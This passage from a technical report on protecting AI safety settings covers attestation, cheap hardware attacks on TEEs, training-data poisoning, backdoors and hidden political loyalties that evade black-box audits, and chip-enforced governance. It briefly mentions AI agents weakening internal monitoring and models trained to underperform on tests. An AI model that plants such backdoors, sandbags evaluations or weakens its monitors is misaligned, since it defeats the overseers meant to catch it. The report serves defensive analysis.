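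Repeated checks cover more cases. The threshold is a single number, so a server can compare it with the signed manifest every minute at almost no cost. Weights take longer, and during the 17 minutes or so that a full hash of a terabyte needs, the check competes with users for the machine. A server can instead split the weights into a million blocks of a megabyte each, record their hashes after loading, and test 1,000 random blocks in about a second. The chance of catching a change is approximately

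P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

where f is the fraction of blocks that changed and k is the number of blocks tested. If an attacker has changed 1% of the blocks, the test misses the change less than once in 20,000 tries. If only one block has changed, each test has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Frequent samples are therefore good at detecting a swapped model, but the company still needs an occasional full pass for small edits.

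Whoever controls the server may also control the program that checks its settings, so the company should have a separate machine send test conversations through the public service and check the results. For example, it could send harmless text that the filter is known to score at 0.60. At a threshold of 0.50, the service must block this text, and if the text gets through, something is wrong. The tests have to look like ordinary traffic, or an attacker could treat them differently.

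Restarting servers every day also helps, because each restart forces a new measurement. Renewing the key for the weights every day without a restart is weaker, because a compromised server could keep the old key or the decrypted weights in memory.

### Cheap physical attacks

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that break TEEs with small devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham, and WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM's device cost $50. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack worked on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP in machines with DDR4, an older generation of server memory, and let the attacker alter protected memory or return it to an earlier state.

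WireTap was worse for attestation because it exposed an Intel signing key that an attacker could use to forge reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue (2026) extended this to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel TDX. They put the cost at under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and extracted other signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection, by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer. A key server that doesn't check whether the processor and accelerator are in the same computer could accept such a report too.

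The fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attacker needs $159 worth of parts, one brief visit to the machine and control of its software. Server TEEs can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, so an attacker can pass off old data as current, as in the rollback of a manifest. On Intel TDX, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. They could also read other customers' protected memory, though they showed this only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The effect on AMD was more limited.

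| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; $50 | Contents of protected memory, which the attacker could also alter |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access for under 45 minutes; under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access for minutes and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; other signing keys on AMD |
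| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software; $159 in parts | Forged attestation and protected memory on TDX; less on AMD |

The manufacturers' position has hardly changed. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD said the same and planned no firmware updates, according to the Ritual engineer's essay. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so machines already in use will stay vulnerable.

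Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 method from ETH Zurich that let a dishonest cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD servers, with a success rate of 100%. AMD treated this as a flaw in its product and issued firmware updates. Another attack from the same series, XCA's *Mior* (2026), also forged valid reports using only software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers it together with Skyfall, which exposes data but is not reported to forge attestation. A company should accept reports only from machines with current firmware and expect the list of acceptable versions to change several times a year.

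### When the owner is the suspect

An AI developer that wants to keep out foreign hackers can accept the risk of most of the physical attacks. Large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and few intruders could open a server there unnoticed. De Meulemeester and colleagues list more plausible ways to gain physical access, such as a corrupt technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels access. These are serious threats, but the developer can at least search its staff and inspect its machines.

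Guarding the building doesn't help when the party being checked controls it. A regulator may want proof that a company runs its filter at 0.50, or the owner of a leased model may want proof that the borrower hasn't removed a usage limit. The company or the borrower can open its own machines, with as much time as it likes and nobody to raise the alarm. With one key stolen through TEE.fail, it could sign false reports on behalf of any machine, including one it hasn't attacked, and those reports would pass a basic check of Intel's signature.

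The risk from stolen keys therefore grows with the number of processors that a checker accepts. If each of 10,000 accepted processors had a 0.01% chance of having its key stolen, again an illustrative figure, there would be a 63% chance that at least one key had been stolen. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors in places known to be secure, or only individually listed ones. A list limits the damage from keys stolen elsewhere, but if the suspect controls the listed machines, someone independent still has to guard or inspect them.

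Researchers disagree about how much to expect from TEEs in this role. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling it a bad idea to treat the host as an enemy. In her view, the technology makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive to be routine. That is useful, but it falls far short of securing a system against its owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware checks on AI developers in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), but they also list protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly states, as an open problem. Sealed enclosures around AI chips are one proposed solution.

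### What the measurements leave out

A server can run the approved software and settings while the service as a whole does not behave as approved, because other computers control what reaches the model and what happens to its answers. xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 posts on an update to code outside the language model.

A router is a program that distributes requests among servers. Suppose the filter runs on its own attested machine with a threshold of 0.50. Someone who reprograms the router could send 1% of the draft answers to users unfiltered, or direct some users to an older model. Every attested machine would still produce a correct report. As one remedy, the model's server could encrypt its drafts so that only the attested filter can read them. The router could then delay or lose an answer, but could not skip the filter.

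In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing each answer together with the version of the model that produced it, so that a user could detect a substituted model. According to the draft, no production system does this yet, and Sigstore's signatures cover only the stored model files.

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input. A new document can influence the model much as a new line in the system prompt would, but the prompt's hash stays the same. A company can sign a fixed collection, such as its own manuals, and add the collection's hash to the manifest, but it can't do this for the open web.

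Tool servers carry out the actions that a model requests. The manifest might permit a tool called "search", and the company running that tool could later let it send email too. Neither the permission nor any measurement on the model's server would change. If the developer runs the tool itself, it can also measure the tool's server. For an outside tool, the developer can restrict which data the tool receives and which networks the tool can reach, and cut it off if its behaviour changes.

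The gap can even be in the server's startup process. The Ritual engineer reports that Google's cloud supplied configuration tables to protected virtual machines without publishing signed values to check them against. Those tables can contain code that the operating system runs, so an operator could have changed the machine's behaviour without altering the signed firmware. A company should therefore list every input that can affect an answer, from startup tables to tool results, and mark which ones its attestation reports cover.

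## Why approved settings do not guarantee safe behaviour

A server can pass every attestation check, run exactly the files listed in the signed manifest and still give dangerous answers. A valid signature proves that a file is the one the quorum approved. Whether the file is safe depends on how the company made it, what the approvers could find out about it and what users later do with it.

The main objection to protecting safety settings with hardware and shared approval is that approved settings can still lead to unsafe behaviour. The protection preserves whatever the quorum signed, including its mistakes. If the quorum signs a harmful model, the servers will run it and reject a better one until enough keyholders approve the replacement. Bybit's signers might have stopped the theft if their screens had shown the real transaction, but no screen can show an approver what a terabyte of weights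 will do.

### No separate part of the weights to lock

Locking would be easier if a model's safe behaviour depended on a small, known part of its weights. The company could freeze that part and retrain the rest as often as it liked. Some researchers have looked for such a part by comparing a model's weights before and after safety training. They hoped the main directions of change would affect safety and little else.

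In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five open models with up to seven billion weights. They trained the models further, either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the supposed safety directions. Keeping these directions instead of random ones made both the maths training and the harmful training more effective. In another test, they trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the safety directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at maths.

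These tests covered only fairly small models and linear directions, so a more complicated separation might exist. Until somebody finds one, the lock has to cover all the weights. A hash does this automatically, but every retraining then needs a new approval, even if the company only wanted to improve the model's maths. That approval shouldn't be a formality, because earlier research that Ponkshe and colleagues cite found that further training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety.

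The lock must also cover adapters, which are small files of extra weights that a company can load alongside a model to change its behaviour. Adding an adapter does not change the hash of the main weights, so the manifest needs a separate hash for each adapter.

Training is harder to protect than the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change so often during training that there is no stable hash to compare them with. The quorum can approve a finished checkpoint, but its signature does not show how the checkpoint was produced. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so an auditor could rerun them and compare the results. Fully repeating a frontier model's training would be extremely expensive.

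### Poisoned training data

Before anyone signs a model, an attacker can poison its training data by adding material that teaches it something unwanted. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. 100 documents were not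 enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The result matters because attackers can post text on the public web, where developers collect much of their training data. But the backdoor did little harm. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex harmful policy. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training after the initial training on web text. In a related experiment, they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

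Hu, Hu and colleagues later partly filled this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models with up to four billion weights, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts. It scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a model without poison, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

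This attack used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish. However, the success rate rose with model size, and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

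Training on clean data sometimes deactivates a backdoor, but a company can't assume that its own clean data will repair a model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. The same kind of training hardly affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted at the start.

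Filtering the training data helps, but the filter has to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of the poisoned text. An attacker would need to plant a thousand times as much text as without the filter, but that would be only 0.00029% of the data. The calculation assumes that 250 poisoned documents getting past the filter would be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any in the study.

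### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, in which an attacker makes a model worse (for example, less intelligent or slower), and subversion, in which the attacker makes it serve their own aims. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because the model does badly on ordinary performance tests, but a subverted model may do as well on them as one that has not been subverted.

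A consistent political bias is the easiest form of subversion to find, since testers can repeatedly ask the model about politically sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without needing a fixed trigger. They think current models cannot scheme in this way but may soon be able to.

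A more limited version is already possible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that could lead to actions helping this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They refused when the same situation involved a different politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to.

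The researchers then tried to find the loyalty by talking to the models, without looking at their weights. They used five methods, from direct questions to indirect ways of drawing out the behaviour, and varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Success of the five methods on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
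| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |

An automated auditing program also failed to separate the loyal models from the originals at these levels of knowledge. When it was given both the politician's identity and the situation, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest model without any loyalty training gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even this result was hard to interpret.

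Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. These numbers are small, and a sample of 100 would contain about a dozen poisoned conversations, so fewer than half of them received the highest rating. But one clear example is enough for an auditor to start an investigation.

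The loyalty was also much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger with a fixed response worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. If this holds for larger models, an attacker who wants subtle behaviour has to leave more evidence in the training data, though better training methods may reduce the amount. The experiment did not test methods that examine the weights directly, which might detect loyalties that do not show up in conversations with the model.

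### Harmful inputs after signing

A model that has not been poisoned can also misbehave after the quorum has signed it, even though every hash still matches the manifest. Ponkshe and colleagues note that users know ways to get around the safeguards of safety-trained models. An agent may also follow instructions it finds in web pages, emails and files written by strangers.

AI systems can behave unsafely without an attacker, as OpenAI agents did when they weakened internal monitoring. Poisoning before deployment can also combine with later input to cause unsafe behaviour. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, so nobody had to plant anything once the model was in use.

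A quorum can't approve inputs, because nobody knows in advance what users will write. But the company can require new tests with the latest known attacks each time the manifest is renewed. People keep finding new ways to mislead models, so test results from the day of signing may be out of date when the manifest expires 30 days later. Repeating the tests also gives the keyholders new results to examine, even when no setting has changed.

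### What the approvers should sign

Before they sign, approvers could demand not only a hash but also an evidence package, a set of documents that gives them grounds for a decision. It contains evaluation results, data provenance (where the training data came from and what the company did to it) and the differences from the last version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar signed record of each checkpoint's data sources, training settings and test results. They also recommend a log of who approved the model's release, which tests it went through and how it should behave.

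The manifest can include the hash of the evidence package, so nobody can replace the evidence later. The package must also contain the hash of the files the company tested. Otherwise the company could test one model and release another.

Evaluation results are good at finding common failures and bad at finding rare ones. Suppose the testers draw 3,000 conversations at random from real use and find no dangerous answer. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then below about

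3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

For a service with ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance about a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

Data provenance addresses part of this weakness, but checking each data set separately is not enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name Michael, which had appeared in every request for the original lists. An auditor who read the 5,000 lists, or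 trained a test model on them alone, would have found no sign of this behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern with harmful behaviour. After they mixed clean data into the training set, the rate of misaligned answers under one system prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The evidence package should therefore describe the full training mixture, and the tests should use a model trained on all of it.

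The differences from the last version are the most useful part of the package when reviewing text, but the least useful when reviewing weights. The company can compare how the old and new models respond to the same inputs, which finds broad changes but can easily miss narrow ones. The secretly loyal models, for example, were almost indistinguishable from the originals in ordinary conversations.

### Repeating the tests independently

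The team that wants to release a model usually also prepares the evidence, and that team may be careless or dishonest. An independent party can calculate the hash of the weights, repeat the tests and sign its own results. This protects against invented results and tests of the wrong file.

Repeating the same tests doesn't protect against a poor choice of tests. An outside auditor who repeated the five methods on the loyal models, without knowing which politician they were loyal to, would also have got 0%. Independent testers should therefore choose some tests of their own and keep them secret until the model is final. They also need access to the training data and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne think conversation alone is unlikely to reveal backdoors or secret loyalties. They say that examining the weights can often reveal backdoors that conversation misses, though an attacker may design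 a backdoor to avoid detection by those methods too.

Wider access increases the risk of theft, because each additional copy of the weights is another target. The testers could instead work on the company's machines, provided that they can verify the hash themselves and the company can't alter their results.

### The strictest lock for readable settings

The company should put its strictest locks on the settings that approvers can judge, even though the weights have the greatest influence on behaviour. A readable setting can have fixed limits that no quorum can exceed in an ordinary manifest, such as the HSM's cap of 0.80 on the threshold. No comparable limit exists for weights, although changes to them still need the larger quorum.

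Readable settings also limit the damage from a bad model. Because nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, restricting them to approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These are all permissions that approvers can read and a manifest can protect. If the permissions don't let an agent download and run programs, a backdoor designed to make it do so achieves little. Permissions are less useful against harmful text, such as encouragement to commit violence, for which the company has to rely on its filter.

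Approvers can also misjudge a text they have read in full. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. The prompt might look harmless to a reader, and the model might behave well in every test that uses a different prompt. The company should therefore test all the files and values in a manifest together.

### Two changes compared

Before raising the filter threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, approvers can ask for a sample of the answers that score in between and read them. Suppose the evidence package contains these illustrative results:

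| Test | Threshold of 0.50 | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations blocked, out of 5,000 | 19 | 4 |
| Dangerous test answers let through, out of 1,000 | 20 | 90 |

At ten million conversations a day, the change would prevent about 30,000 wrong refusals, but it would also let through four and a half times as many of the dangerous test answers. The keyholders can weigh these effects, ask for results at 0.60 or refuse to sign. An outside tester can check the figures quickly. The test answers may be easier to recognise than those a determined attacker would obtain, so the true risk could be higher. Even so, the evidence would probably have stopped manifest 42, which the company later had to replace.

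With new weights, any answer can change.

| | Threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| What approvers can read | The old and new numbers and the affected answers | Test reports and a description of the data |
| Data provenance | Only relevant if the filter itself has changed | Needed for the full training mixture |
| Independent repeat of the tests | Quick and cheap | Slow, with access to weights and data |
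| What an approval can reasonably mean | The approvers accept a known trade-off | The tests found no unacceptable problem in this file |

Approval of new weights provides weaker assurance, which is a reason to limit their first release. The first manifest could last seven days instead of 30, apply to a small share of users and permit fewer tools. The company can remove these limits one at a time if nothing goes wrong, though a week without incidents is no evidence against a backdoor that an attacker plans to use later.

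The company should also keep the evidence packages after the release. If somebody later finds poisoned documents in a data source, the company can use the provenance records to identify every model trained on that source. The quorum can then sign a new manifest that returns the service to the most recent model trained without it.

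## Rules enforced by AI chips and changed by agreement among states

A company that signs its manifests and checks its servers can stop doing so because it owns the machines, and a government can order it to stop. States that agreed to limit AI development would need restraints that still work when the owner of the chips wants to break them. Two designs from 2025 build such restraints into the chip or into a sealed box around it. Several states could share the keys that authorise changes in both designs.

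### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor, called the guarantee processor, that sees all the data and instructions going to and from the chip. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce a ruleset, a list of conditions in its firmware that the chip has to meet to keep working. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control the ruleset.

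One possible rule would protect safety settings directly by letting a device send a model only to other approved devices, which would run it only with prescribed safeguards. Another country could then run a model in its own data centre, but it could not raise the filter threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 or copy the weights to a machine without the filter.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the network card as the most promising part for outside developers to turn into a guarantee processor. The card connects the chip to the rest of the data centre, and a processor there can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's computing power.

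A limit on training is harder to enforce, because the devices have to count operations across thousands of chips without counting any twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each device kept only a single total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, though the chips did only 3,000 between them. Each device therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that has influenced its data. For a million chips, this log would be about 30 megabytes.

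An owner could still try to restart the count by loading a half-trained model disguised as new training data. As one defence, the devices could reject large amounts of outside data until an auditor had vouched for it or had known its hash for three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer would then need ten stages and more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

Like many HSMs, the device erases its secret keys if its sensors, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall, detect tampering. Without the keys it can't sign statements, which is enough protection if other states only want to verify what the chip has done. To enforce a limit, the device must also destroy the chip, because an owner who only wants the computing power doesn't need the keys. It could do this with a surge of voltage or by permanently changing thousands of tiny electrical links inside the chip. Petrie and colleagues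 would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Cooling makes the enclosure harder to secure. A single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid may have to pass through the wall, and an attacker might get in through any opening.

### How a device accepts new rules

A new ruleset arrives as a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne publish a short program that checks the update using the separate signatures described earlier, with states instead of employees holding the keys. The guarantee processor accepts the update once it has valid signatures from n of the m approvers on its list. The device also needs rollback protection. Different changes can require different numbers of signatures, so a smaller majority might adjust a number within an agreed range while a new ruleset needs a larger one. An update can even replace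 the list of approvers. That change should have the strictest rule, because Bybit's attackers took over its wallet with this kind of update.

An owner who dislikes a new ruleset may refuse to install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring each chip to have a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest ruleset the chip may run. The licence can arrive on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. However, if licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

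### Three blocs and one ruleset

States have to decide how many of them must agree to a change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a simple arrangement in which all approvers, probably a few major states or groups of states, must sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after about three months, and then the chips lock. If the approvers can't agree on a new ruleset, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

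Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign any new ruleset. Their chips run ruleset 7, which limits training to 10²⁶ operations and expires on 31 March. In February, new test results alarm A and B, and they propose ruleset 8, which lowers the limit to 10²⁵. C, which has the most advanced developers, refuses to sign, so ruleset 8 is not adopted. Requiring unanimity keeps any bloc from imposing rules for its own benefit, but it also lets the bloc most willing to take risks decide how much risk everyone takes.

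Ruleset 7 still expires on 31 March. If an extension also needed all three signatures, any bloc could threaten to shut down everyone's chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. The threat would be most dangerous if that bloc had secretly learned to bypass the lock, because its own chips would keep running.

If an extension needs only one signature, nobody can carry out that threat, but cheating becomes easy. C could publicly sign ruleset 8, then secretly sign an extension of ruleset 7 and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips would have no way to detect that ruleset 8 existed.

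If an extension needs two signatures, C can no longer do this alone. But A and B can then refuse to sign unless C accepts ruleset 8 or hands over some of its technology, because C's signature alone can't keep its chips running. A and B might be able to keep their own chips running by signing an extension and not giving C the file.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can block it | Who can secretly keep the old rules in use |
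|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one bloc |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Any one bloc | Only all three together |

In general, if an extension needs e of m signatures, m − e + 1 approvers can block it and e can secretly sign an extension. The two numbers add up to m + 1, so for a given m, making blackmail harder makes cheating easier. Having more approvers relaxes this trade-off, since with five approvers and e = 3, either abuse takes three approvers. However, five approvers will find it harder than three to agree unanimously on a new ruleset.

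Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret double-signing. Chips could report which ruleset they run, but a state could claim to have lost some chips in transit and move them to a secret site. Alternatively, each approver's private key could exist only inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

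### Votes, fallbacks and ratchets

If a new ruleset needed only two of the three signatures, C would lose its veto, and A and B could adopt ruleset 8 without it. They could also write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by C. Major states would therefore probably insist on having enough votes to block a change. If a ruleset needs n of m votes, blocking it takes m − n + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is m − n in the notation used here, but this leaves the others with exactly the n votes they need.) For example, if a ruleset needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it.

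A baseline ruleset would make expiry less drastic. A chip would fall back to permanent, more restrictive rules instead of locking completely. These rules might allow any computation on a small cluster, or models that the approvers had once confirmed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no majority could take these uses away. C would have less to fear from A and B, though it would still lose the ability to develop frontier models. But any security flaws in the baseline ruleset would also be permanent unless the chips' owners agreed to fix them, and early versions of flexHEG probably couldn't support a permanent fallback.

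States could also try to restrict future rules in advance, but such restrictions are hard to write in terms that a processor can check. For example, no program can test whether a ruleset unfairly disadvantages one country.

A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, is easier to build. If chip owners can refuse updates, they will install only those that permit more. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious AI incident. The first ruleset would ban all large computations, and later ones would add exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. A ratchet prevents abusive new demands, but it also stops states from tightening a limit that proves too loose or making owners repair a faulty one.

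Some might even welcome a system in which AI development stops unless every major state keeps agreeing to it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if expiry affected only chips used for research and development, so that a failed negotiation would not shut down critical services.

### Would states keep to the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two blocs to work out when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing an AI race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth 0. Cheating starts a race, and it doesn't pay if

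W × (1 − D) × P < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P is the probability that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. With W = 1.5 and D = 10%, the agreement holds as long as P is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a government values winning, and rival governments can only guess at that.

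The model also gives some reason to doubt that chips should enforce the rules. If a state finds a way around an enforced ruleset, its rivals' chips remain locked while it races ahead, which raises P. If the chips only verify what their owners do, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, but it would leave every side with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so any of them could start a dangerous race overnight.

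### Thousands of locks in one chip

An attacker who defeats a flexHEG device's guarantee processor defeats the whole lock. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock across the AI chip in thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and stops that task when the block's authorisation runs out.

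Each block keeps an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on and falls with every authorised operation. To refill it, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of states. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The owner can't reuse an old licence because each request contains a different number. The chip stops by default because an authoriser can't reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown place.

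The blocks would take up little space. The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors per block at four transistors each. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The share would be smaller on a chip with more transistors.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. However, a design flaw or a stolen signing key could affect every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends using several designs in each chip, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum for every use of a key. One of the designs doesn't use cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 that the block has picked at random. After about 100 licences, an attacker might know half the bits and would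 have to guess about 25 of the 50. At one guess per second, finding a valid licence would take about a year.

| | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the lock | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Thousands of blocks inside the chip |
| What it can check | Many properties of the chip's work | Whether the licence is valid |
| What an attacker must defeat | The enclosure or the processor | Most of the blocks, without breaking the chip |
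| Use with existing chips | Possible in some versions | No |

The off-switch is probably harder to break but can't distinguish between safe and dangerous uses. Petrie suggests later versions could tie licences to particular model weights. Until then, the authoriser would have to use other evidence, such as an audit, to decide whether the owner deserves a new licence.

### Backdoors and attacks by the owner

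A state could reasonably worry that hardware designed elsewhere contains a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose publishing the design and having rival states develop it together, with a reason given for every choice. If the states trust each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only if both gave the same output. But then either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its processor give a different output. With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty or malicious processor could not disable the chips.

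Even a perfect design doesn't help if the factory builds something else, so inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one in 1,000 and an attacker has altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the attacker has altered only one device, the chance of finding it is 0.1%. Sampling therefore works much better against illegal training, which requires many altered chips, than against model theft, which may require only one.

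The owner's physical access is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably break the best enclosures available today. Cheap attacks on TEEs since then, which need only brief access to a machine, are another reason not to rely on an enclosure alone. They argue that secretly breaking thousands of devices is much harder than breaking one, especially in a data centre with cameras, seals and visits by inspectors. This argument is convincing for large training runs, but less so for a stolen model or a state that no longer cares about getting caught.

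### Chips and rules out of reach

The agreement would not control chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the mechanism to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the changeover would have ended between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting older chips could shorten the changeover. Until it was complete, states would have to register and inspect large stocks of older chips, and better training methods would keep increasing what those chips can do.

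Limits on operations would also miss small computations. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No realistic limit would be low enough to catch this. Gomes still wants hardware checks, but only together with software safeguards, institutional supervision and legal liability.

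A more basic difficulty is that chips can't detect whether a model is dangerous. They can count the operations used in training, but that is only a rough indication of what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could run standard tests during training and stop if a model exceeded a limit. But a developer could train the model to do badly on those tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Hidden loyalties would be at least as hard to rule out. But a chip could verify that it runs a particular model with a particular filter, since that only requires comparing hashes and numbers. Rules about safety settings are therefore among the easier ones to enforce.

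### When the approvers abuse their power

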